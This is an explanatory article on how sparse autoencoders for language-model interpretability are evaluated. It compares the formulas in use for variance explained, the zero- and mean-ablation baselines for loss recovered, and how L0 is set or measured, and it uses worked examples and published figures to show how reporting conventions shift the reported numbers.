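# Sparse autoencoder metrics: how reporting conventions change variance explained, loss recovered and L0

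## What do variance explained, loss recovered and L0 measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to try to separate the concepts a model represents, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and is therefore hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, connects this to superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts in its internal vectors than those vectors have dimensions.

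Developers usually sum up an SAE's quality in three numbers. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely the SAE's output matches the original vectors. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces those vectors. L0 is the average number of learned directions the SAE uses per token. Each number also depends on conventions, which are measurement choices that change the reported figure without changing the SAE.

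### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. With layer normalization left out, as in Barez and colleagues, layer $\ell$ computes

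$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers up to $\ell$ have added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

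An activation is the vector at one token position and one place in the network. That place is called the hook point, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of the MLP in layer 20.

### What the SAE computes

An SAE takes one activation $x$ with $d$ components and processes it in two steps. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, lightly adapted,

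$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The result $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, called latents, where $M$ is much larger than $d$. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each non-zero latent by its direction, then adds the results and a constant to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

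The original training recipe minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the summed size of the latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a high coefficient pushes more latents to zero at the price of lost information, and a low one buys accuracy with a denser code that people find harder to interpret. Without any penalty the SAE could reproduce its input and separate nothing.

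Training penalizes the size of the latents instead of the number that are active, because that number is a step function and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single latent $f$ whose correct value is 1. Training minimizes $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which has its minimum at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the latent settles at one half, although $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction with the same number of active latents. Several newer SAE types were designed largely to avoid shrinkage.

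Even without shrinkage, fidelity and sparsity are in tension, because each additional active latent gives the decoder another direction for reducing the remaining error in its reconstruction of $x$. *Jumping Ahead* states that, for a given training method and number of latents, greater sparsity typically means lower fidelity. Comparisons between methods therefore use curves of fidelity against sparsity, each made from several SAEs trained at different sparsity levels.

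### SAE types, and where L0 comes from

The types of sparse autoencoder that matter for interpreting published figures differ in their activation function $\sigma$, which determines whether L0 is set in advance or results from training.

A ReLU SAE uses $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, so a latent is active whenever its input to the function is positive. The developer picks $\lambda$, trains the SAE, and then counts the active latents.

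A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Inputs below the threshold become zero, and inputs above it pass through unchanged. An ordinary ReLU lets weak false positives through, and lowering the bias to suppress them also shrinks the true positives. A separate threshold can suppress them without that shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds by penalizing the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the step at the threshold. L0 is still an outcome of training, because the penalty coefficient doesn't correspond to a fixed count. To bring JumpReLU SAEs close to 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

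A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and zeroes the rest, so the developer sets L0 before training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK for OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their code also applies a ReLU, which would reduce L0 below $k$ if any of the $k$ largest values were negative, but they found that these values were almost always positive.

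BatchTopK, which sits in between, keeps the $nk$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the average is $k$ per token in training, but individual tokens may use more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches. L0 must then be measured, and it need not equal $k$ on text unlike the training text. It also varies widely between tokens within one SAE. In theirs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80, with a peak at the low end from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special token that many models expect at position zero.

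The distinction between setting L0 and measuring it is less sharp than it once was. *Jumping Ahead* also describes a penalty of the form $\lambda(\|f(x)\|_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which steers a JumpReLU SAE towards a chosen L0. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite for its Gemma 3 models as covering all layers of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The suite consists of JumpReLU SAEs, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* specifies a quadratic L0 penalty for their training. Such a target guides training but doesn't fix the L0 on a particular evaluation text, which still has to be counted.

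### The three metrics in their plainest form

The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial competitor that outputs the average activation $\mu$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|_2^2}.$$

A variance explained of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average activation, and negative values are possible. Many papers instead report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is also called normalized mean squared error. Some papers use other formulas under the same names. The metric takes little compute because it needs only stored activations and the SAE. Its weakness is that it counts equally large errors the same, whether or not they lie in directions that affect the model's output.

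Loss-based metrics address that weakness by letting the model run on. The evaluator replaces the activations at the hook point with their reconstructions, lets the remaining layers finish, and records the cross-entropy loss. This is the spliced loss, and its excess over the model's original loss is the delta loss. Loss recovered puts the excess on a scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

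where the ablated loss comes from a run with a destroyed activation at the hook point, either all zeros or the dataset average. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, write the same quantity as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}} - H_0)$, with zero ablation for $H_0$; multiplying out shows that the two forms agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has an original loss of 3.0, a spliced loss of 3.2 and an ablated loss of 13.0. The delta loss is 0.2 and the loss recovered is 98%.

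L0 is the expected number of non-zero latents, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$. It is a proxy for readability because it is the average number of latents a person would have to inspect to see what the SAE found at one token. L0 ignores magnitude, so a barely active latent counts as much as a dominant one.

FVE and delta loss usually improve together, but one can improve without the other. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but had a lower delta loss only at $k = 16$. At $k = 64$, the two metrics therefore rank the SAE types in opposite order. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ well beyond its training value in trained TopK SAEs, reconstruction error became substantially worse, while the effect on the model's loss was milder.

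### The measurement as a pipeline

Behind each reported number stands a sequence of operations, and a convention can enter at nearly every one.

1. Choose the text. The corpus is a convention, and so is the number of tokens sampled from it. One metric sheet can even mix samples. On Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a public site for browsing SAEs, the reconstruction figures rest on 409,600 tokens and the sparsity and variance figures, including an L0 of 80.47, on 4,096,000.

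2. Tokenize the text and cut it into sequences. Here the evaluator fixes the context length and decides whether a BOS token goes in front of each sequence. *Jumping Ahead* reports metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all, whereas Gao and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens throughout.

3. Run the model and read the activations at the hook point. The SAE itself dictates the hook point, but a developer who has trained SAEs at many layers still chooses which ones to show.

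4. Rescale the activations. Some developers divide by one constant for the whole dataset, others treat every token separately, and some leave the activations alone. In OpenAI's GPT-4 work each vector had the mean of its own components subtracted and its length set to one before the SAE saw it, and the team computed reconstruction error on these rescaled vectors.

5. Encode and decode. The weights leave no freedom, though a BatchTopK SAE can run either with its batch rule or with its fixed threshold, and the two need not give the same L0.

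6. Drop some tokens. *Jumping Ahead* leaves padding and the start and end markers out of its averages. Other evaluators may keep them.

7. Average. For L0 this is a plain mean over tokens. FVE is a ratio, and evaluators can average before or after dividing.

8. For the loss metrics, undo the rescaling, splice the reconstructions back in at the hook point and finish the forward pass. The evaluator decides which positions receive a reconstruction and which keep the original activation.

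9. Compute the spliced loss and compare it with the original loss and, for loss recovered, with an ablated one. The ablation baseline is the convention at this point.

The SAE processes each token separately, so excluding a token from FVE or L0 removes its effect, apart from its small share in the dataset mean. In the spliced run, however, attention in the later layers carries information forward, so a bad reconstruction at one token can raise the loss at later tokens even if the evaluator excludes that token from the average. To remove its influence, the evaluator has to keep the original activation at that position.

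### Why "inflation" needs a case-by-case check

A single reporting convention can improve one metric and worsen another. Suppose an evaluator tests an SAE on 90 ordinary tokens, each with a squared error of 20, a squared distance of 100 from the mean activation and 60 active latents. The FVE is 0.80 and L0 is 60. Now suppose the evaluator also counts 10 tokens close to the mean, each with a squared error of 15, a squared distance of 20 and 5 active latents. If the mean is held fixed, the average squared error falls to 19.5 and the average squared distance to 92, so FVE falls to 0.79. L0 falls to 54.5, which makes the SAE look sparser even though its weights haven't changed.

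If the extra tokens had been far from the mean and easy to reconstruct, FVE would have risen as L0 fell, and both metrics would have looked better. The direction of the change depends on the properties of the tokens, and the same is true for rescaling, context length and choice of layer. Anyone claiming that a developer's convention inflated a result needs to name the metric and measure it under the alternative convention.

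### Why a fidelity figure needs its L0

An SAE with an FVE of 0.9 could be excellent or useless, depending partly on $k$, the number of latents active at once. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation, because the decoder then has about as many directions to combine as the vector has components. At $k = 512$, with an activation dimension of 768, the latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs already fired densely and had less interpretable effects on the model's output.

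Variance explained also changes a lot across ordinary values of $k$. The same team fitted a formula for normalized error on GPT-4 activations as a function of the number of latents and $k$. For 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 at $k = 32$ and about 0.34 at $k = 128$. Variance explained therefore rises from roughly 0.58 to 0.66 with the same training method and dictionary size.

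Comparisons are unreliable when L0 values match only roughly. Bussmann and colleagues criticize *Jumping Ahead* on this point, saying that it picked the JumpReLU SAEs nearest to each desired sparsity and so compared SAEs with significantly different L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole range against baselines. The number of latents should also be reported alongside L0. Both *SAEBench* and the OpenAI paper describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct perfectly by using a separate latent for every possible activation but would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

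At equal L0 and width, the SAE with the better reconstruction is not always the better SAE. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and compared a trained SAE with one they built by hand from the true features. With both restricted to an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88. The trained SAE achieved the lower error by combining features that tend to occur together into single latents. This is a toy setting, and the true number of active features in a real language model is unknown, so it is hard to say how often the effect distorts published comparisons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low, and in that range the SAE with the higher FVE at matched sparsity can be the worse one.

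## Which formula stands behind "variance explained"?

At least five formulas are in use under the name "variance explained". The one defined above is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance from the mean activation. All five use the same activations and reconstructions, but they differ in what the evaluator subtracts before squaring and in whether the evaluator divides before or after averaging.

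Let $x_n$ be the activation at token $n$ out of $N$, with $d$ components $x_{nj}$. Let $r_n = x_n - \hat{x}_n$ be the reconstruction error, with average $\bar{r}$ over the tokens. The table gives the fraction unexplained, so the reported variance explained is one minus the entry.

| Form | Fraction of variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| (a) pooled | $\sum_n \lVert r_n \rVert^2 \,/\, \sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2$ |
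| (b) per-token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left( \lVert r_n \rVert^2 / \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2 \right)$ |
| (c) per-dimension | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \left( \sum_n r_{nj}^2 \,/\, \sum_n (x_{nj} - \mu_j)^2 \right)$ |
| (d) uncentred | $\sum_n \lVert r_n \rVert^2 \,/\, \sum_n \lVert x_n \rVert^2$ |
| (e) residual-variance | $\sum_n \lVert r_n - \bar{r} \rVert^2 \,/\, \sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2$ |

An evaluator can also combine them, for instance by leaving out the mean and averaging token by token.

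### Dividing before or after averaging over tokens

Suppose the evaluation text has two equally common kinds of token and the overall mean activation is zero. One kind has a squared norm of 100 and a squared error of 20. The other has a squared norm of 10,000 and a squared error of 100. The pooled formula divides the total squared error by the total squared norm, so the variance explained is $1 - 120/10{,}100$, or 98.8%. The per-token formula averages the unexplained fractions of the individual tokens, 0.20 and 0.01, so the variance explained is 89.5%.

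The pooled form is also an average of per-token fractions, weighted by each token's squared distance from the mean. In the example, the distant tokens carry 99% of the weight. If an SAE failed completely on the nearby tokens, with a squared error of 100 on each, the pooled figure would fall only to 98.0%, while the per-token figure would fall to 49.5%. A high pooled score therefore shows that the SAE reconstructs the large deviations well, but it can still reconstruct half of the tokens poorly.

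The gap between the two forms has an exact expression. Write $u_n$ for the unexplained fraction at token $n$ and $D_n$ for its squared distance from the mean. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{(a)} = \text{FVU}_{(b)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u, D)}{\mathbb{E}[D]}.$$

The per-token form gives a lower variance explained than the pooled form when the SAE has larger relative errors on tokens near the mean, which makes the covariance negative, and a higher one when the larger relative errors are on distant tokens. With errors of 5 and 2,000 in the example above, the pooled figure is 80.1% and the per-token figure is 87.5%. The covariance matters most when there are outlier tokens with very large norms, mainly the beginning-of-sequence token.

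The per-token form has its own weakness because its denominator can be close to zero. For example, 99 of 100 tokens might have an unexplained fraction of 0.2, while the other has a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 20. That token's unexplained fraction is 20, which lowers the average variance explained from 80% to 60%. It would have almost no effect in the pooled form.

Some evaluators report a per-token ratio under a different name. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) includes a "relative error norm", the mean over tokens of the relative L2 error. This is a ratio of lengths, so readers have to square it before comparing it with unexplained variance. At a single token, an error 0.3 times as long as the reference vector corresponds to an unexplained fraction of 0.09.

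### The formula in SAELens and SAEBench

The difference between the pooled and per-token forms became widely known through a LessWrong post by Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex), a research scientist at Apollo Research. He warned that people were using different definitions of explained variance. He considered the pooled form the sensible one, but SAELens, a widely used library for training and evaluating SAEs, and SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, both computed the per-token form. He and a colleague could not think of a natural quantity that the per-token form corresponds to.

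One reader replied that the per-token version had to be a bug, since it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be near zero. The reader also doubted that the code computed this version, because it appeared to sum the numerator and denominator separately. Heimersheim answered that those sums run over the components of each vector. The code then divided them to get one ratio per token and averaged the ratios over tokens in a later line. The reader agreed that the pooled form was more principled, but Heimersheim had the impression that people regarded the two as alternative definitions and had to pick one.

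The critic has the better case about the name, because a share of variance should be a part of some total, and an average of per-token ratios is not. The per-token form is still defensible as a measure of fidelity because it weights every token equally, which may suit a researcher who will study latents on ordinary tokens. But no evaluator can defend comparing a score from one form with a score from the other.

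Heimersheim compared SAEs with clustering to test whether SAEs reconstruct activations well because activations really are sums of sparse features, or only because the data fall into clusters. He took activations from two layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that represents each point by the average of its cluster. Each token then has a single active "latent", so L0 is 1. He first found that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match. A second baseline, which applied principal component analysis (a method for finding the directions of greatest variance) before clustering, beat the SAEs at most values of L0.

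He had computed the clustering figures with pooled sums and copied the SAE figures from Neuronpedia, where they were per-token averages. He had matched the corpus and the context length of 128 tokens, but not the formula. After switching every point to the pooled formula, he withdrew the claim. K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, comparable to basic SAEs and below the better ones, and the second baseline did about as well as basic SAEs. He did not consider the corrected result evidence for or against SAEs. The mismatch had made the SAEs look worse than they were, so inconsistent formulas do not always favor the developer.

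The choice between the two forms matters less within one layer. Heimersheim plotted them against each other for several SAEs and found that their unexplained fractions were roughly proportional, but with a different ratio in layer 3 than in layer 4. If one SAE has half the error of another at every token, both unexplained fractions halve, and the ratio between them depends only on how far the layer's activations lie from their mean. An evaluator who ranks SAEs at a single layer will therefore usually get the same order from either form. The distribution of these distances differs between layers and between models, so no fixed factor converts one form into the other.

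Even within a layer, the proportionality is an observation about particular SAEs. As Heimersheim notes, it holds when a method does no better or worse on points near the mean. In the earlier example with two kinds of token, the first SAE has errors of 20 and 100. A second SAE with errors of 10 and 300 scores lower when pooled (96.9% versus 98.8%) but higher per token (93.5% versus 89.5%). The choice of formula could therefore change the ranking of methods that distribute their error differently across tokens.

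A reader has to check the code to find out which form of the formula produced a published SAEBench figure. Karvonen and colleagues name mean squared error and loss recovered when they describe the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, but they write out a formula only for loss recovered. Heimersheim said he was in touch with them about replacing the per-token form or offering both forms. The SAELens notes in *Releases* (2025) cover versions 6.11.1 to 6.14.2, from September and October 2025, and list no change to the variance formula. They do list a fix in version 6.14.2 that made the default behavior of the library's evaluation function match that of its command-line tool, so in earlier versions the settings could also depend on which of the two an evaluator used.

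The SAEBench code continues to change along with SAELens, so SAEBench's package description, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, directs anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's results to a separate branch, "stable_paper_version", which fixes the version of every dependency. The date of a reported value is therefore a poor guide to its formula. To identify the formula, an auditor needs either the version of the code or the stored activations and enough time to compute both forms.

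### Averaging over dimensions

Heimersheim also mentions the per-dimension form, which computes the unexplained fraction for each component of the activation vector and then averages over components. This average gives a component with little variance the same weight as one with a lot.

If activations have two uncorrelated components with variances of 90 and 10, and mean squared errors of 9 and 8, the pooled form gives $1 - 17/100$, or 83%. The component scores are 90% and 20%, which the per-dimension form averages to 55%. Reconstructing the second component does little to reduce a squared-error training loss, but the per-dimension form penalizes an SAE for reconstructing it poorly.

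The per-dimension result also depends on the choice of axes. If the errors are also uncorrelated, rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives each new component a variance of 50 and an error of 8.5. The per-dimension form then gives 83%, although only the coordinates have changed. The pooled form gives 83% before and after the rotation, because rotation preserves lengths. This dependence on axes is a serious objection to the per-dimension form when the axes have no special meaning, but a weaker one when they do, as with the individual neurons of an MLP.

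The same choice arises for crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that can reconstruct activations at several layers at once. Joining all layers into one vector and pooling lets the layer with the largest variance dominate the score. In the discussion under Heimersheim's notice, one participant advised against this and recommended computing variance explained separately for each layer, then averaging only if the results are similar.

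### Leaving out the mean

The uncentred form divides by the average squared norm of the activations. That norm splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu\|^2.$$

The uncentred form doesn't subtract the mean activation, so its denominator is the variance plus the squared mean, which is larger than the variance unless the mean is zero. The error in the numerator is the same in both forms, so the uncentred pooled figure can be higher than the centred one but never lower. With a variance of 100, a squared mean of 300 and an error of 20, the centred form gives $1 - 20/100$, or 80%, and the uncentred form gives $1 - 20/400$, or 95%.

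The uncentred formula also changes which baseline scores 0. That baseline now always outputs zeros, and one that always outputs the mean activation scores 75% in this example. An SAE can output the mean activation using only its decoder bias, with no active latents.

An evaluator who knows the mean and the variance of the activations can convert an uncentred figure into a centred one:

$$\text{FVU}_{(a)} = \text{FVU}_{(d)} \left(1 + \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2}\right).$$

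Heimersheim's logs show the size of this effect, because his first clustering code also didn't subtract the mean. With 4,096 clusters, correcting the computation lowered the variance explained from 88.9% to 85.7% in layer 3 and from 80.4% to 72.0% in layer 4. Heimersheim describes the change only as a corrected computation of explained variance, but the numbers closely fit the formula. If only the denominator changed, the ratio of the old unexplained fraction to the new one should be constant within each layer. In layer 4 it is about 0.70 with either 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, and with or without principal components, which implies that the squared mean is about 43% of the variance. In layer 3 the ratio is about 0.78, which implies about 29%.

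Heimersheim classed this error as minor next to the mismatch between pooled and per-token averages. It was minor for his argument, but it matters more when comparing layers. The drop in variance explained from layer 3 to layer 4 was about 8 points without centring and 14 points with it. Converting between the two forms multiplies the unexplained fractions of all SAEs at one hook point by the same number, so their ranking is the same with or without centring, but that number differs between layers.

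### When a constant error disappears

The residual-variance form subtracts the average error before squaring. The total error splits in the same way as the squared norm did, into the variance of the errors and the squared length of their average, so

$$\text{FVE}_{(e)} = \text{FVE}_{(a)} + \frac{\|\bar{r}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}.$$

If the variance is 100 and the error is 20, of which 5 comes from an offset that is identical at every token, the pooled form gives 80% and the residual-variance form 85%. The gap is much larger if an evaluator subtracts the mean activation before encoding and forgets to add it back after decoding. With the squared mean of 300 from the earlier example and an otherwise perfect reconstruction, the residual-variance form gives 100% and the pooled form −200%. In a spliced run, the language model would receive badly displaced activations.

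General-purpose software makes this form easy to use by accident. Lightning AI's *Explained Variance*, which documents a PyTorch metric, defines the score as one minus the ratio of the variance of the residual (target minus prediction) to the variance of the target. For outputs with several dimensions, it averages the scores uniformly by default, as does scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score*. A researcher who passes a matrix of activations and their reconstructions to the Lightning function therefore gets the residual-variance and per-dimension forms combined. If a component of the target is constant, its score is not finite, and scikit-learn by default substitutes 1.0 if the prediction is perfect and 0.0 if it is not.

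Statisticians usually use different names for the two quantities. *EVS*, from the documentation of PerMetrics, another metrics library, distinguishes the explained variance score, which removes the mean error, from $R^2$, which uses the raw sum of squared errors. Programmers outside interpretability have also confused the two. A report filed with the developers of Apache Spark, a data-processing system, pointed out that Spark's explained variance used the variance of the residuals where Wikipedia's definition uses their sum of squares. Readers often can't tell from the wording alone which one an evaluator means. Heimersheim describes the numerator of his preferred form as the variance of the residuals, but his formula does not subtract their mean.

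The Spark report adds that the two agree when the predictor is unbiased, as a linear model with an intercept is on the data that it fits. For an SAE the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ plays the part of the intercept. Where it appears only in the decoder, as in the equations given earlier, setting the derivative of the average squared error with respect to it to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[x - \hat{x}] = 0.$$

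An SAE that has fully converged on plain squared error therefore has no constant error on its training distribution, so both forms give the same value there. They can give different values when the evaluation text differs from the training text, when the training loss was something other than squared error on the raw activations, or when the evaluator has scaled or centred the activations incorrectly. Computing both takes little extra compute, and a gap between them points to one of these causes.

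### Averaging over batches

Activations for millions of tokens rarely fit in memory together, so evaluators process them in batches. If the code keeps running totals of the error and the variance and divides once at the end, batch size doesn't affect the result. If it computes variance explained for each batch and averages the values, batch size becomes a hidden setting that can change the result.

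Suppose two batches of equal size share a known mean. The first has a variance of 100 and an error of 20, and the second has a variance of 400 and an error of 40. Their scores are 80% and 90%, which average 85%, but the pooled score is $1 - 60/500$, or 88%. With a fixed mean, using one token per batch gives the per-token form, and putting the whole dataset in one batch gives the pooled form. For the two kinds of token at the start of this section, random batches of two tokens would average 94.2%, between the per-token 89.5% and the pooled 98.8%.

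SAE Bench recommends using the same batch size for every SAE being compared, because some evaluation steps may otherwise give slightly different results. Its example is training a binary mask, but a ratio averaged over batches is also sensitive to batch size, for the reason just described.

Estimating the mean activation within each batch also makes the variance explained too low. A batch's own mean lies closer to its tokens than the dataset mean does, so the denominator is too small. For $n$ independent tokens, the expected variance is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$. At $n = 10$, a variance of 100 becomes 90, and an error of 20 gives a variance explained of 77.8% instead of 80%. At $n = 4{,}096$, the difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

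But tokens from the same document are not independent, so a large batch can behave like a small one. If 70 of the variance of 100 lies within documents and 30 between them, a batch made from one long document has a variance of about 70 around its own mean, and the same error of 20 gives a variance explained of about 71%. With eight long documents in the batch, the expected variance is about 96 and the variance explained is about 79%. The number of separate documents in a batch can therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

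## What is "loss recovered" measured against?

Loss recovered is one minus the ratio of two increases in the language model's loss. The numerator is the delta loss, and the denominator is the increase when the evaluator ablates the activations, so the score depends on the ablation method.

The Gated SAE paper (Rajamanoharan et al.) and the SAEBench paper (Karvonen et al.) calculate loss recovered with equivalent formulas and the same baseline, zero ablation, so the results would be the same for the same SAE and text.

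### How the baseline sets the scale

Suppose a model has an original loss of 3.3 and a spliced loss of 3.45. Assume that zero ablation raises the loss to 10 and mean ablation raises it to 7. Both ablated losses are invented for the example. The two scores are

$$1 - \frac{0.15}{6.7} = 97.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{0.15}{3.7} = 95.9\%,$$

while the delta loss is 0.15 in both cases. A more destructive baseline enlarges the denominator, which raises the score of every SAE whose spliced loss is above the original loss. If the original loss and both ablated losses are known, a reader can convert one score into the other by multiplying the unrecovered share by the ratio of the two gaps. Here 2.24% times 6.7/3.7 gives 4.05%.

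A large gap also puts most SAEs in the top few points of the scale. In the example, doubling the delta loss to 0.30 would lower the zero-ablation score only to 95.5%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a series of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose loss recovered rises from 0.979 at an L0 of 107 to 0.997 at an L0 of 1,924. This rise of only 0.018 reduces the unrecovered share by a factor of seven, from 2.1% to 0.3%. Over the same range, an automated score for how well the latents can be explained falls from 0.844 to 0.689.

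SAEs with partly random weights can also do well on loss-based metrics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen and found that they did only modestly worse than fully trained ones. A variant whose decoder directions could change slightly matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

### What zero and mean ablation do to a model

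Zero ablation in the residual stream deletes the token embedding and everything the earlier layers have added to it. If the evaluator does this at every position, the later layers receive only zero vectors, which carry no information about the text. Mean ablation removes just as much information, because it puts the same average vector at every position, but that vector is closer to the inputs the later layers received in training.

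The difference matters because a model can do worse than knowing nothing. A model with no information could give every token the same probability. For Gemma-7B, whose output layer has 256,128 entries, that would produce a loss of $\ln 256{,}128$, or 12.45. The original loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured for this model is 2.54, and zero-ablating the residual stream raises it as follows:

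| Residual stream at layer | Loss after zero ablation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 |
| 13 | 30.36 |
| 20 | 19.59 |
| 27 | 12.45 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so no further layer processes the zero vector, and the model's prediction is uniform. When the zero vector is inserted at any of the other three layers, later layers turn it into confident wrong predictions. A ReLU SAE at layer 13 with an L0 of 14.3 had a spliced loss of 3.44 and a loss recovered of 96.8%. With a uniform prediction as the baseline, its loss recovered would be 90.9%.

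The same problem arises when researchers remove single components from a model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant attention head or MLP can give later components inputs outside their usual range, and that replacing its output with the mean is much less likely to do so. In the paper's experiments, the researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they used zero ablation.

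Zero ablation and mean ablation are both still in use as baselines. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) specifies zero ablation on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public text corpus. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation because zeros push modern networks away from valid activations, and calls the mean a stricter baseline.

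Mean ablation also requires choosing which activations to average. *Feature Starvation* averages over the batch, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* averages over a reference dataset. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the normalized activation to zero and then reverses the normalization, which gives the dataset mean only if the normalization subtracts that mean.

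### Why scores at different hook points are not comparable

Zeroing an MLP or attention output does far less damage than zeroing the residual stream, because it removes only one of the many vectors that add up to the stream. The increase in loss from zeroing, which is the denominator of loss recovered, is then small, so an SAE that barely raises the loss can still get a poor score.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs at three sites in layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with an original loss of 1.970. These three have similar sparsity:

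| Site | L0 | Zero-ablation loss | Spliced loss | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 21.0 | 27.866 | 3.242 | 1.272 | 95.1% |
| MLP output | 18.5 | 2.015 | 1.984 | 0.015 | 67.4% |
| Attention output | 20.6 | 1.976 | 1.973 | 0.003 | 57.2% |

The residual-stream SAE has by far the highest score, although it adds more than 400 times as much loss as the attention SAE. It also has fewer latents (49,152 versus 196,608), but that doesn't affect the scale. A reader who saw only the last column would rank the three SAEs by added loss in exactly the wrong order, because the scores rise as the added loss rises.

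*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, reports the same pattern in delta loss, which is consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP and attention SAEs. It conjectures that this is because each layer's output is typically small relative to the residual stream, so even a large relative error in that output is a small error in the stream. It gives the same explanation for why mean ablation raises the loss far more in the residual stream than at the other two sites. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation as the baseline therefore doesn't make scores from different sites comparable.

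The pattern has exceptions. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss to 26.1, more than twice the 12.45 from zeroing the whole residual stream there. A loss recovered score for an MLP SAE is therefore hard to interpret without the loss after zeroing the MLP output.

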